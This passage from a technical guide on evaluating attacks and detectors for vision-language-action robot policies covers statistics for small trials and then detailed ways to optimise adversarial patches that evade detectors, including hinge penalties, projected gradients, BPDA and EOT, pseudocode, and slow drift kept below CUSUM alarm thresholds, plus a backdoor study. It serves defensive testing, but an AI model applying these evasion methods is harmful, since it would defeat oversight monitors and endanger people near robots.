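The gains that Horiba and colleagues report for π0.5, from 26.0% to 32.4% under ten patch appearances and from 46.8% to 49.2% under three, rest on 500 rollouts per condition. Without pairing, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

*z* = 0.064 / √(2 × 0.292 × 0.708 / 500) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.292 is the average of the two success rates. A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the first gain passes. The second gives a *z* of about 0.8, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance almost half the time.

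The study tested two policies under two patch frequencies, and the first gain is the largest of the four. Its *p*-value is 2.6%, which is below the 5% threshold for a single comparison but above the 1.25% that a common correction for four comparisons sets for the smallest *p*-value. All four changes were improvements, which is mild evidence that the defence has some effect.

Both conditions used the same 50 starting states for each of ten tasks, but the study does not report how many pairs differed in outcome. The first gain is 32 extra successes, so McNemar's test gives *z* = 32/√(*b* + *c*), where *b* + *c* is the number of pairs that differed. If 100 pairs differed (66 against 34), *z* would be 3.2, much stronger evidence than the unpaired test gives. If 280 differed, *z* would be 1.9 and the gain would no longer be significant. The second gain is 12 extra successes, which would be significant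 only if at most 36 of the 500 pairs differed, and that is unlikely for a policy that samples its actions.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) does publish such counts. It compares policies trained with a new method against baselines on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. When the camera moved, one policy succeeded on 71 tasks where its baseline failed and failed on 9 where its baseline succeeded, which gives a *z* of 6.9. For another policy, built on a different model, the counts were 31 and 28, so its success rate was almost equal to its baseline's even though their outcomes differed on 59 tasks. In an attack evaluation, counts like these would mean that a defence rescues some tasks and breaks about as many others.

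### Perfect scores and claims of no cost

A perfect score still leaves uncertainty about a detector's true detection rate. If the detector catches an attack in all *n* trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on that rate is 0.05^(1/*n*). Wang, Xu and Li's detector scored 20 out of 20 on a physical arm, which gives a lower bound of 86%. A detector that misses one attack in seven would still get a perfect score in about 5% of 20-trial tests. Testers need the exact bound because the usual normal approximation gives a zero-width interval for a perfect score.

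If *n* trials produce no failures, a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n* remains plausible. A claim of at least 95% detection requires 59 detections in 59 trials, and a claim of at least 99% requires 299 in 299. The same calculation applies to false alarms. If none occur in 20 clean rollouts, the true rate could still be 14%.

Sheng and colleagues tested their stall monitor on 208 failures, enough for a useful bound on its miss rate. It missed none, and they put the upper limit on that rate at 2%. The monitor also raised false alarms in 18% of successful rollouts, and in 37% on one task.

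Small samples can also make a defence look free of side effects. Horiba and colleagues' defence hardly changed π0.5's clean success, but with 500 unpaired rollouts per condition, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 6.4. To claim that a defence causes no important loss of clean success, the blue side should agree on an acceptable loss in advance and show that the interval excludes anything worse. If the limit is five points, the defence is truly harmless, and outcomes with and without it differ on 20% of starting states, the blue side needs about 495 pairs of rollouts for an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 95% bound.

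### When rollouts are not independent

All these calculations assume that each rollout or pair is independent. Frames from the same rollout are clearly not independent, and neither are repeated runs from the same starting state. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* ran each model for 6,000 LIBERO episodes, in three passes over the same 2,000 starting states. The extra passes measure the randomness of the policy and simulator more precisely, but they don't show how the model handles new starting states.

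If results come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the actual one divided by

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 300 frames per rollout and a correlation of 0.5, *D* is about 150, so each rollout provides about as much information as two independent frames. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which accounting for correlation within groups more than tripled the standard errors. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the number of independent samples by nine.

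Whether tasks count as groups depends on the claim. If testers claim only that a defence works on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, those tasks are fixed, and the number of starting states within each task matters. If they claim that it works on tasks of this kind, they have a sample of ten tasks, however many rollouts they run on each. For Horiba and colleagues' first gain, a correlation of 0.05 within each task would reduce *z* from 2.2 to 1.2.

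A thousand rollouts under one optimised patch can measure that patch's effect very precisely, but the red side usually makes a claim about its method. Another run of the optimiser from a different random pattern could produce a much stronger or weaker patch. Horiba and colleagues used one patch for each policy.

A clustered bootstrap handles both kinds of group by resampling whole groups instead of single rollouts. For a design that tests every patch on every task, it works as follows:

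1. Draw as many patches as the experiment used, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each combination of a drawn patch and a drawn task, take all its paired results together and compute the average difference over all combinations.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval.

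Suppose the red side optimises five patches and tests each on 200 starting states. The undetected harm rates are 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 65%, an average of 30%. If testers treat the 1,000 rollouts as independent, the 95% interval runs from 27% to 33%. If they bootstrap by resampling the patches, it runs from 14% to 50%. Even this is too narrow, because a bootstrap underestimates variation when there are few groups. A standard *t*-interval on the five averages runs from 2% to 58%.

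Running more starting states would hardly narrow these intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from the patches. Doubling the number of patches would narrow the intervals by roughly 30%. With a single patch, every resample contains the same patch, so the bootstrap cannot measure this uncertainty. The patches also have to be independent, so each needs its own random starting pattern and, ideally, its own training rollouts. Versions saved at different steps of one optimisation run don't count as separate patches.

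Researchers who train robot policies have the same problem. *PAVE* (2026) tests three separately trained policies per task in 100 trials each and treats the sample size as three, not 300. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) acknowledges that its intervals omit variation between training runs, because measuring it would be very expensive. In the partial-observation study, optimising a patch took less than a minute on one GPU, so testing only one patch is harder to justify than testing only one trained policy.

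Grouping does not always widen the interval. Sheng and colleagues ran three pairs from each of 324 starting states on their hammering task. A bootstrap that kept the three pairs together gave an interval of 9.4 to 17.7 points for the gain. Treating all 972 pairs as independent would give 9.3 to 17.6. Pairs from the same starting state share its difficulty, but taking the difference within each pair probably removes most of that effect.

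### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Testers on a physical robot see results one at a time and may be tempted to stop once the difference becomes significant. This increases false positives, because each extra look at the data is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. If two conditions are equally good and testers apply an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points, they will declare a difference about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten looks. Adding trials when a result just misses significance causes the same error.

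A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, STEP. Before the first trial, testers choose an error rate, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials they will run. For every possible combination of successes so far, STEP computes in advance whether to declare a winner or continue. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials, so the total chance of wrongly declaring a policy better stays below the chosen rate whenever the test stops. If the trials run out first, it makes no decision.

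The table shows when STEP would have stopped on recorded trials. The first three comparisons used a physical robot, and the others used a simulator. The limits are per policy.

| Task | Success rates (%) | Trial limit | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a spill | 28 and 80 | 50 | 8 |
| Folding a towel | 56 and 92 | 50 | 19 |
| Carrot on plate | 68 and 76 | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on towel | 8.4 and 38.6 | 500 | 36 |
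| Eggplant in basket | 40.0 and 56.4 | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes | 0 and 3.0 | 500 | 225 |

STEP saves many trials when the policies' success rates differ widely. On the three simulated tasks together, it needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two older sequential tests and 1,500 for a fixed plan. In the carrot comparison, the rates were too close to separate with 100 trials. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would require a limit of 500 if the true rates equalled the measured ones.

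STEP keeps only each policy's total successes, so with matched rollouts it can't use which starting states gave the policies different outcomes. It also accepts only success-or-failure results.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, removed the second restriction with a test called N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. It starts with an evidence value *X* of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

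*X*ₙ₊₁ = [1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)] *X*ₙ.

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that N-SCORE sets using only earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, a success for the new policy paired with a failure for the old one multiplies *X* by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. Equal scores leave *X* unchanged.

Testers declare the new policy better when *X* reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. If the new policy is no better, *X* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers can therefore check *X* after every pair. The argument depends only on the average difference within a pair, so it should also hold for rollouts from matched starting states.

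The next table gives the total number of rollouts for five simulated and five physical tasks from the large behavior model study. Comparisons that reached no decision are counted at their maximum number of rollouts.

| Setting | Fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Most of N-SCORE's advantage over STEP here comes from using finer scores, which give partial credit. When both used only success or failure, N-SCORE needed slightly more rollouts than STEP. Partial credit also changes the claim being tested. A defence could help the robot complete more subtasks under attack without preventing any collisions, so testers should use a finer score only if it measures the harm they care about.

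Both tests assume that each trial is an independent draw from the same set of situations. If testers run the tasks in order and stop early, they may never reach the later ones, so they should shuffle the starting states first. If they stop early while testing one patch, their conclusion applies only to that patch.

Comparing many detectors requires a further correction. Six detectors make 15 pairs, so dividing a 5% error rate equally leaves 0.33% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed under this correction. It passes the error allowance of each settled comparison to the remaining ones and runs more trials where the ranking is still unclear. On physical robots, it needed up to 50% fewer trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee. It can also use simulator results to predict which comparisons will be easy. If the simulator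 is wrong, the test takes longer but its error rate stays the same.

### Choosing a winner on the test rollouts

A real attacker can make many patches and use the best one, so the red side may do so too. But choosing the patch on the test rollouts and then reporting its score from those same rollouts inflates the score. Suppose 20 patches each have a true 50% chance of causing failure, and testers run each one on a separate set of 100 rollouts. The best patch will score about 59% on average, by chance alone. On fresh rollouts, it would score around 50%.

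A hundred rollouts is a realistic number. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of natural-looking patches, bases its result for each LIBERO suite on a single run of 100 trials. This is fine if the attackers chose the patch on other rollouts, but if they chose it on the same 100, luck could inflate the result considerably.

The blue side can make the same mistake with thresholds, detector designs or the strength of a correction. If 20 settings all have a true undetected harm rate of 20%, the best of them will show about 13% over 100 rollouts. Neither pairing nor a sequential test applied to each setting separately prevents this. If none of the 20 settings improves on the baseline, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

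Keeping the test states separate prevents these errors. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* uses 300 to 1,000 simulated episodes per setting in its early stages to find promising candidates. Its final stage tests a fixed list of them on 3,000 new scenarios, and no candidates may be added once results come in.

Retesting can change a result considerably. In an early round on 768 pairs, Sheng and colleagues' correction system raised success by an average of 6.9 points over four tasks. They then wrote down their rules and repeated the test with the same configuration on five times as many pairs from new starting states. The gain fell to 3.9 points, and nearly all of it came from one task.

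## Building an attacker that optimises against the detector

An adaptive test is informative only if the red side attacks well, and in published tests it often doesn't. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the defenders had already run adaptive attacks, but better attacks still broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences. The better attacks used only well-known techniques, which were available to the earlier testers but which they had applied poorly.

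### Adding the detector to the objective

Without a detector, the attacker minimises only the attack loss *A*(*p*) of a patch *p*. This loss is low when the policy's actions are badly wrong. UADA's sum of (*s* − *f*)² is one example. The same patch has to work throughout a run, so the attacker averages the loss over many frames. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which introduced the UPA-RFAS attack, also averages over random patch positions and caps the patch's area.

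A detector adds a suspicion score *S*(*p*) and a threshold τ. The obvious way to include it is a weighted penalty:

minimise *A*(*p*) + λ*S*(*p*),

where the weight λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. Wang, Xu and Li attacked their own detector this way, adding λ times its score to the UADA loss and trying a range of weights.

But the attacker doesn't need the lowest possible score, only one that raises no alarm. The actual problem has a constraint:

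minimise *A*(*p*) subject to *S*(*p*) ≤ τ.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker can choose between three patches.

| Patch | Attack loss (lower is more harmful) | Suspicion score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.45 | No |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |

The medium patch is the best choice because it does the most harm without raising an alarm, but no value of λ makes the weighted penalty select it. When λ is below 0.625, the strong patch has the lowest total, and the detector catches it. When λ is above 0.625, the weak patch has the lowest total, because the penalty still favours a lower score even when a patch no longer raises an alarm. A tester who tried every weight would wrongly conclude that the attacker must choose between getting caught and doing little harm.

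A hinge penalty fixes this by charging only for the part of the score above the threshold:

minimise *A*(*p*) + λ max(0, *S*(*p*) − τ).

The penalty is now zero for the medium and weak patches and 0.4λ for the strong one, so any weight λ above 0.75 selects the medium patch. In practice, the attacker aims for a score slightly below τ, since scores vary from frame to frame. The weight still needs tuning, because a very large value can make the optimiser jump back and forth across the threshold.

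In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used a hinge penalty against a detector that checks how closely an image's internal features resemble those of training images with the same label. The penalty fell to zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training images. They split the attack into two phases so that each could have its own weight, first finding an image that fooled the classifier and then altering it until the detector accepted it. The attack succeeded on handwritten digits, but the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing.

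Wang, Xu and Li's objective has no hinge, although their detector has a threshold, set so that fewer than 5% of clean training images with a random-noise patch added would raise an alarm. With a hinge, an attacker who knows the threshold could stop lowering the score once it reaches that value and focus on the robot's actions.

### When the two gradients conflict

Attackers usually improve a patch by gradient descent. The gradient of a quantity is the direction of change that increases it fastest, so each step moves the patch a little in the opposite direction. When there are two quantities to lower, a step that lowers one can raise the other.

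*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) describes a common result as perturbation waste. The optimiser pushes the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer, or it fools the classifier while the detector still flags the input. Tuning the weight λ may not help, because a value that suits the end of the optimisation can be wrong at the start.

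Their first remedy is to work on one objective at a time. At each step, the attacker checks whether the classifier already gives the wrong label. If not, the step lowers the attack loss, and otherwise it lowers the detector's score. The attacker never works on a condition that already holds, and it needs no weight to balance the two objectives.

Turns can still undo each other when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The second remedy therefore removes the conflicting part of each step. If **a** is the gradient of the attack loss and **b** the gradient of the detector's score, the attacker replaces **a** with

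**a**′ = **a** − (**a**·**b** / **b**·**b**) **b**,

which is at right angles to **b**. A small step along **a**′ leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

For example, suppose the gradient of the attack loss is **a** = (2, 1) and the gradient of the detector's score is **b** = (−4, 0). Their sum is (−2, 1), and a small step of size η against it lowers the detector's score by 8η but raises the attack loss by 3η. The projected gradient is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers the attack loss by η without changing the score. Progress is slow, and there would be none if the two gradients were exactly opposite.

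Bryniarski and colleagues tested both remedies on four published detectors of manipulated images. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the attacker's chosen wrong label without triggering an alarm. The detectors had a false positive rate of 5%, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range.

| Detector | Defenders' own evaluation | Taking turns | Projected gradients |
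|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 37.4 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | not run | 98.8 |

Neither remedy is always better. Projection did much worse than taking turns on Dense Layer Analysis, though both reached 100% success when the attacker could change pixels by about 3%. The table compares new attacks with the defenders' older ones, not with a carefully tuned weighted penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from handling the gradients better. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to other defences.

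An attacker that alternates between disrupting the policy and evading the detector needs a different test for when to switch on a robot than on a classifier, because a label is either right or wrong but an action can be wrong by any amount, from a tiny deviation to a violent swing. The detector's threshold gives a clearer test. The attacker can lower the detector's score whenever it exceeds the threshold and otherwise push the actions further off course.

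### Lessons from thirteen re-tests

The most general lesson Tramèr and colleagues drew from their attacks is to keep the attack simple. The designers of one detector had attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary attack that strongly fooled the classifier. They then ran a binary search along the line between the original and altered images for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. A simple attack is also easier to fix because it can fail for fewer reasons.

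The attack should optimise against the whole defence where possible. One defence blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its designers tested it by making several attack images separately and averaging them, and the classifier was still about 57% accurate. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every optimisation step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same classifier had without the defence.

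An attacker facing a defence with many parts may only need to optimise against the part that matters most, as long as the final test uses all of them. The defenders' ablations, which remove one component at a time, can show which part that is. In the tests of RECLAIM by Zhu and colleagues, success under UADA fell from 52.92% to 4.17% without the component that keeps an edit in place between searches and remembers earlier ones. Restricting the defence to a single type of edit only lowered success to 47.92%. An attacker would therefore gain more by disrupting how RECLAIM chooses and keeps a region than by making the patch survive each kind of edit.

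The loss also has to track real success, so that improving the loss always improves the attack. One defence in the re-tests has a separate detector for every class and uses only the one for the predicted class. Its designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although only one would be used. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and then tried to fool only that class's detector. They repeated this for each wrong class and kept the best result. This reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate.

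Even with a good loss, the choice of optimiser can change how robust a defence appears. An ensemble of classifiers kept 48% accuracy under attack in its designers' evaluation. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and running it for 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three repetitions from different starting points reduced it to 7%. A different algorithm, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original, eventually reduced accuracy to 0%.

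These themes are not strict rules. Against another ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used a loss that didn't match the defence's voting rule, and the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

The blue side can also train on adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains detectors this way, alternating between altering images to evade the detector and updating the detector to catch them. Tramèr and colleagues caution that training on weak attacks works poorly. One defence they examined did worse after such training than a standard classifier that was trained on attacks but lacked the defence.

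### A detector that looked for fragile predictions

One of the thirteen re-tests shows how a change of objective can matter more than extra computing. The detector, called The Odds are Odd, relies on the idea that noise disturbs a classifier's prediction more on a manipulated image than on a normal one. It measures the predicted class's lead over each other class in the classifier's raw scores, then adds random noise to the image and measures again. If the lead shrinks too much, the detector raises an alarm:

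suspicion = lead without noise − average lead with noise.

Common attacks fail this test for two reasons. Some maximise the classifier's confidence, which produces an abnormally large lead. Others make the smallest change that flips the label, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between classes that noise often flips it back. The designers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, but it still maximised confidence, so the lead remained abnormally large.

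Tramèr and colleagues looked for an image with an ordinary lead. They took a normal image of another class, *x*ₜ, and adjusted the attacked image *x*′ until the classifier gave both nearly the same raw scores *z*:

minimise ‖*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*x*ₜ)‖².

This objective contains no detector term or weight. The new attack fooled the classifier every time. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught 17% of the attack's images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

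An attacker could try the same approach on a robot policy, using a patch that makes the policy's internal features resemble those of a real, clean frame that calls for a different movement. The policy would then choose the wrong action while its features looked ordinary. A small patch may not copy the features closely enough, and a detector that uses joint readings could still detect a mismatch unless the arm is in a similar position in both frames.

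### Tools for awkward defences

Gradient descent needs the loss to respond smoothly to small changes in the patch, but many defences contain steps that prevent this, such as rounding pixel values or choosing the region with the highest score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced a workaround called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the non-smooth step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image and returns something similar, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

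UADA does something similar by averaging the action bins by probability, since choosing a single bin would give no useful gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a more elaborate substitute for the steganalysis detector, which counts how often particular differences between neighbouring pixels occur. They replaced the counts with a smooth version, trained a second detector on the smooth counts and used that detector's gradients. They had also rebuilt the original detector with a small neural network as its final classifier, so their 98.8% applies to the rebuilt version.

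Computing gradients as if the step did nothing would work badly against RECLAIM. When RECLAIM paints over a patch, the patch's pixels stop influencing the policy, but the approximate gradient would be calculated as if they still did. A better target is the decision to edit. RECLAIM considers an edit only if the region receives at least a set share of the policy's attention, so an attacker could put a hinge penalty on the attention the patch receives. The defence also has a memory and can reapply an earlier edit for up to 120 control steps after last choosing it. The attacker would therefore have to optimise over consecutive frames, because optimising over single frames would leave out the memory.

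Randomness calls for a different tool. If a defence makes random choices *r*, a gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over *n* draws at every step:

gradient ≈ (1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*p*, *r*ᵢ).

Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Using BPDA alone, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35%. Averaging gradients over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. ME-Net's designers had restarted the attack many times, which is a poor substitute for averaging because every restart still follows unreliable gradients.

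An attacker can sometimes use a few well-chosen cases instead of random draws. One speech detector in the re-tests transcribes an opening portion of the recording, of random length, and checks it against the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues built recordings that passed at 25%, 50% and 75% of the length, and these also passed at the lengths in between.

Averaging doesn't help if the loss itself is unsuitable. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the randomised detector that held up best in 2017 by combining the classifier and the detector in one loss function, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. Its uncertainty score varied so much in scale that no single weight for it worked. They then dropped the score from the loss and searched for images that fooled many randomly altered copies of the classifier at once, because the uncertainty is low when all the copies agree, even on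 the wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

An attacker targeting a robot policy has to average over the policy's sampling and any randomness in the detector. For a printed patch, the attacker should also average over changes in lighting and viewing angle.

If no useful gradient is available, the attacker can estimate one from outputs alone. A common method changes the patch slightly in random directions **u**ᵢ and compares the losses on either side:

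gradient ≈ (1/*n*) Σ **u**ᵢ [*L*(*p* + σ**u**ᵢ) − *L*(*p* − σ**u**ᵢ)] / 2σ,

where σ is the size of the change. Because it samples a wider area, this estimate can also work where exact gradients exist but mislead. One defence in the re-tests deliberately made its classifier's output jump under tiny changes to the image. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for their strongest version. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

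*Hidden in Plain Sight* includes a robot attack of this kind, which uses only the policy's predicted actions. Carlini and colleagues note that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual for an attack without gradients. OpenVLA took about 265 milliseconds per decision in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so 100,000 queries one after another would take over seven hours. If every query also triggered RECLAIM's full search, they would take almost a week. Such attacks also tend to do badly against randomised defences, because chance differences between two outputs can hide the effect of a small change to the input.

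### From frames to whole rollouts

All these tools optimise a loss on recorded frames, but the evaluation counts failed rollouts. Task success depends on hundreds of decisions and on physical contact, and the usual simulators provide no gradient linking task success to the patch's pixels, so the attacker needs a proxy. A larger error per frame does not guarantee more failures. The attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* uses a different proxy from UADA's. It disrupts how the policy links the instruction to the target objects and makes the robot's path more curved.

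In the detector's part of the loss, the attacker should apply the hinge to each frame and then take the average, because one frame above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a patch scores 0.3 on 270 frames and 0.9 on the other 30. Applying the hinge to each frame gives an average penalty of 0.04λ. If the attacker averaged the scores first, the result would be 0.36 and the penalty would be zero, even though the detector would raise an alarm. The attacker should also apply the hinge to each random draw of the defence before averaging over draws.

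Recorded frames also usually come from clean rollouts, so they leave out the unusual positions that a patched robot soon reaches. The attacker can run an early version of the patch, add the resulting frames to the collection and continue optimising.

Because the frame loss is only a guide, the attacker should make many candidates and choose between them by running the robot. For this, the red side splits its own starting states into one group for collecting frames and another for validation. The whole procedure looks like this:

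```
for each penalty weight λ:
    for each restart:
        patch = new random pattern
        repeat for the agreed number of steps:
            draw frames from the optimisation rollouts
            loss = average over frames of
                   attack loss + λ · max(0, score − threshold + margin)
            update the patch to lower the loss, within the permitted limits
        run the patch against the full defence from the validation states
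        record its undetected harm rate
    keep the best patch for this λ

name the patch with the highest validation result as the main attack
freeze all the kept patches
run each of them once from the test states and report every result
```

The validation rollouts run the complete defence, even if the optimisation used a smooth substitute or only one component. They eliminate patches that succeed against the substitute but fail against the real defence.

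Validation can use up much of the red side's budget. Five weights with six restarts each give 30 candidates, and testing each with 100 rollouts would take 3,000 rollouts. Running all 30 from 20 starting states, and only the best ten from another 80, cuts the total to 1,400. One of the five weights should be zero, to measure how well the same optimiser does when it ignores the detector.

The loop produces one main patch, which is enough to show that an attacker can beat the detector. Estimating how well the method usually works requires several independent patches, and the red side has to rerun the whole loop for each one.

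This version keeps the patch in view throughout. An attacker who can choose when to show the patch can also optimise the timing, including how long to wait between appearances.

### Reporting harm against detection

The sweep over λ produces a series of patches, from ones optimised without regard to the detector to ones that evade it but cause little harm. The table shows possible results, using invented numbers. All figures are percentages of starting states, and a random patch causes harm in 10% of them.

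| Weight λ | Harm | Caught in time | Undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| 1 | 58 | 25 | 33 |
| 10 | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 11 |

A tester who ran only the first patch would report that the detector catches 95% of harmful attacks, and one who ran only the last would report that evading the detector makes the attack almost harmless. Both would be right about the patch they ran, but an attacker would use the middle one, which causes undetected harm in a third of cases. The report should therefore plot harm against the share caught in time for every weight, with the random patch for comparison. Wang, Xu and Li published such a plot, showing how attack success and detectability changed with the weight and where a noise patch would fall on it.

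If the plot has a large gap between the points for two neighbouring weights, the red side should try more weights between them before the test. With a plain penalty, a gap may remain no matter how many weights the red side tries, as with the three patches in the first example.

Each curve applies to one alarm threshold, and attacks that perform alike at one threshold can differ at another. Bryniarski and colleagues report success at false positive rates of 5% and 50%. Their two attacks on the Honeypot detector were almost equal at 5%, with 99.8% and 100% success. At 50%, the attack that takes turns succeeded in 50.5% of attempts and the one that projects gradients in 93%. A robot evaluation could compare attack success at false positive rates of 1% and 5% per rollout.

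For the second curve, the red side should run the loop again at each threshold in the report rather than rescore the same patches against a new threshold. A hinge penalty brings the score down to just below the threshold it was given, so even a slightly stricter threshold could catch most of those patches, whereas an attacker facing the stricter detector would have optimised for it.

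## Attacks spread over a whole rollout

An attacker who optimises a patch on separate frames ignores many of the options that a whole rollout offers. The attacker could instead wait for a moment when the robot can't easily recover, keep each error small enough to pass as noise, or watch the robot before choosing the next input. Most research on such attacks comes from drones, vehicles and industrial plants, where engineers compared sensor readings with predicted motion long before VLA models existed.

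### How small errors add up

Most VLA models command changes in position, so an error in one command stays in the arm's position until a later command corrects it. The policy processes no new image during an action chunk, so the errors add up. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1 mm error per step, which becomes 5 cm by the end of a 50-step chunk.

This example uses invented numbers. A policy runs at 20 steps per second in chunks of eight. A detector predicts each step's movement and raises an alarm if the actual movement differs by more than 4 mm. Normal variation is around 1 mm. An attack pushes the gripper 1 mm to the left at every step. The gripper will miss a cup's handle if it is more than 20 mm off.

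After each chunk, the policy processes a new image and corrects a share *c* of the offset. The offset at the end of chunk *n* is then

*e*ₙ = (1 − *c*)*e*ₙ₋₁ + 8 mm,

which levels off at 8/*c*. The table gives the offset in millimetres.

| Share corrected | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | No limit |
| One fifth | 8 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 23.6 | 40 |
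| Half | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

An attack that adds only a quarter of the detector's limit to each step pushes the gripper too far off after about one second if the policy doesn't correct the offset. If the policy corrects a fifth of the offset each time it processes an image, the attack takes about half a second longer. If it corrects half, the gripper always stays close enough. A policy that processed an image after every step and corrected a fifth of the offset each time would keep the offset from the same attack within 5 mm.

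*SilentDrift* produces such a drift with a backdoor in the training data. When the trigger appeared, success on LIBERO fell by about 93% relative to the same models' success without it. The attack became much more effective when the policy used chunks of four steps instead of single steps. A drift that began 15 cm from the target did about as much damage as one that began far earlier, but one that began at 5 cm had too little time to build up. A gradual push worked about as well as an abrupt one. Smoothing the motion to pass a check on speed and acceleration therefore barely weakens the attack, although the main experiments didn't run such a check.

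Ordinary patches can also cause drift. Wu and colleagues compared the directions of the action errors at successive chunk boundaries, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On LIBERO-Long, the average was 0.81 under the EDPA patch and 0.37 under a random patch. Drift can't fully explain the damage, because the robot recovered far more often from equally large errors in one fixed direction.

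### Detectors that accumulate evidence

A detector can catch small, persistent errors by adding them up. The best-known method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. Let *r*ₖ be the difference between the measured and predicted values at step *k*. The test starts with *S*₀ = 0 and computes

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − δ).

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ, then resets *S* to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average error in normal operation, so *S* usually stays near zero.

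For the gripper, suppose normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and δ is 0.5 mm. For simplicity, the test uses the signed error *r*ₖ, with left as positive. A second sum would cover drift to the right. If the policy corrects nothing, standard formulas give the following averages.

| Drift per step | Steps to alarm, τ = 4 | Offset at alarm | Steps to alarm, τ = 5 | Offset at alarm |
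|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 335 | – | 930 | – |
| 1 mm | 8 | 8 mm | 10 | 10 mm |
| 0.5 mm | 27 | 13 mm | 38 | 19 mm |
| 0.25 mm | 77 | 19 mm | 141 | 35 mm |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms but delays detection of the fastest drift by only two steps. Slow drifts take much longer to detect and carry the gripper further before the alarm, so a patient attacker would choose a slow drift.

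A false alarm every 930 steps, or 46 seconds, is still far too frequent. Keeping false alarms to 5% of 300-step rollouts would require a threshold of about 6.8. The test would then detect the 1 mm drift after 14 steps on average, but would need about 390 steps for the 0.25 mm drift, which is longer than the rollout. By the end of the rollout, that drift could have moved the gripper 75 mm.

Pausing the attack has much the same effect as slowing it down. During a pause, the sum falls back towards zero, while the gripper stays off course unless the policy corrects it.

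### Deviation against time between false alarms

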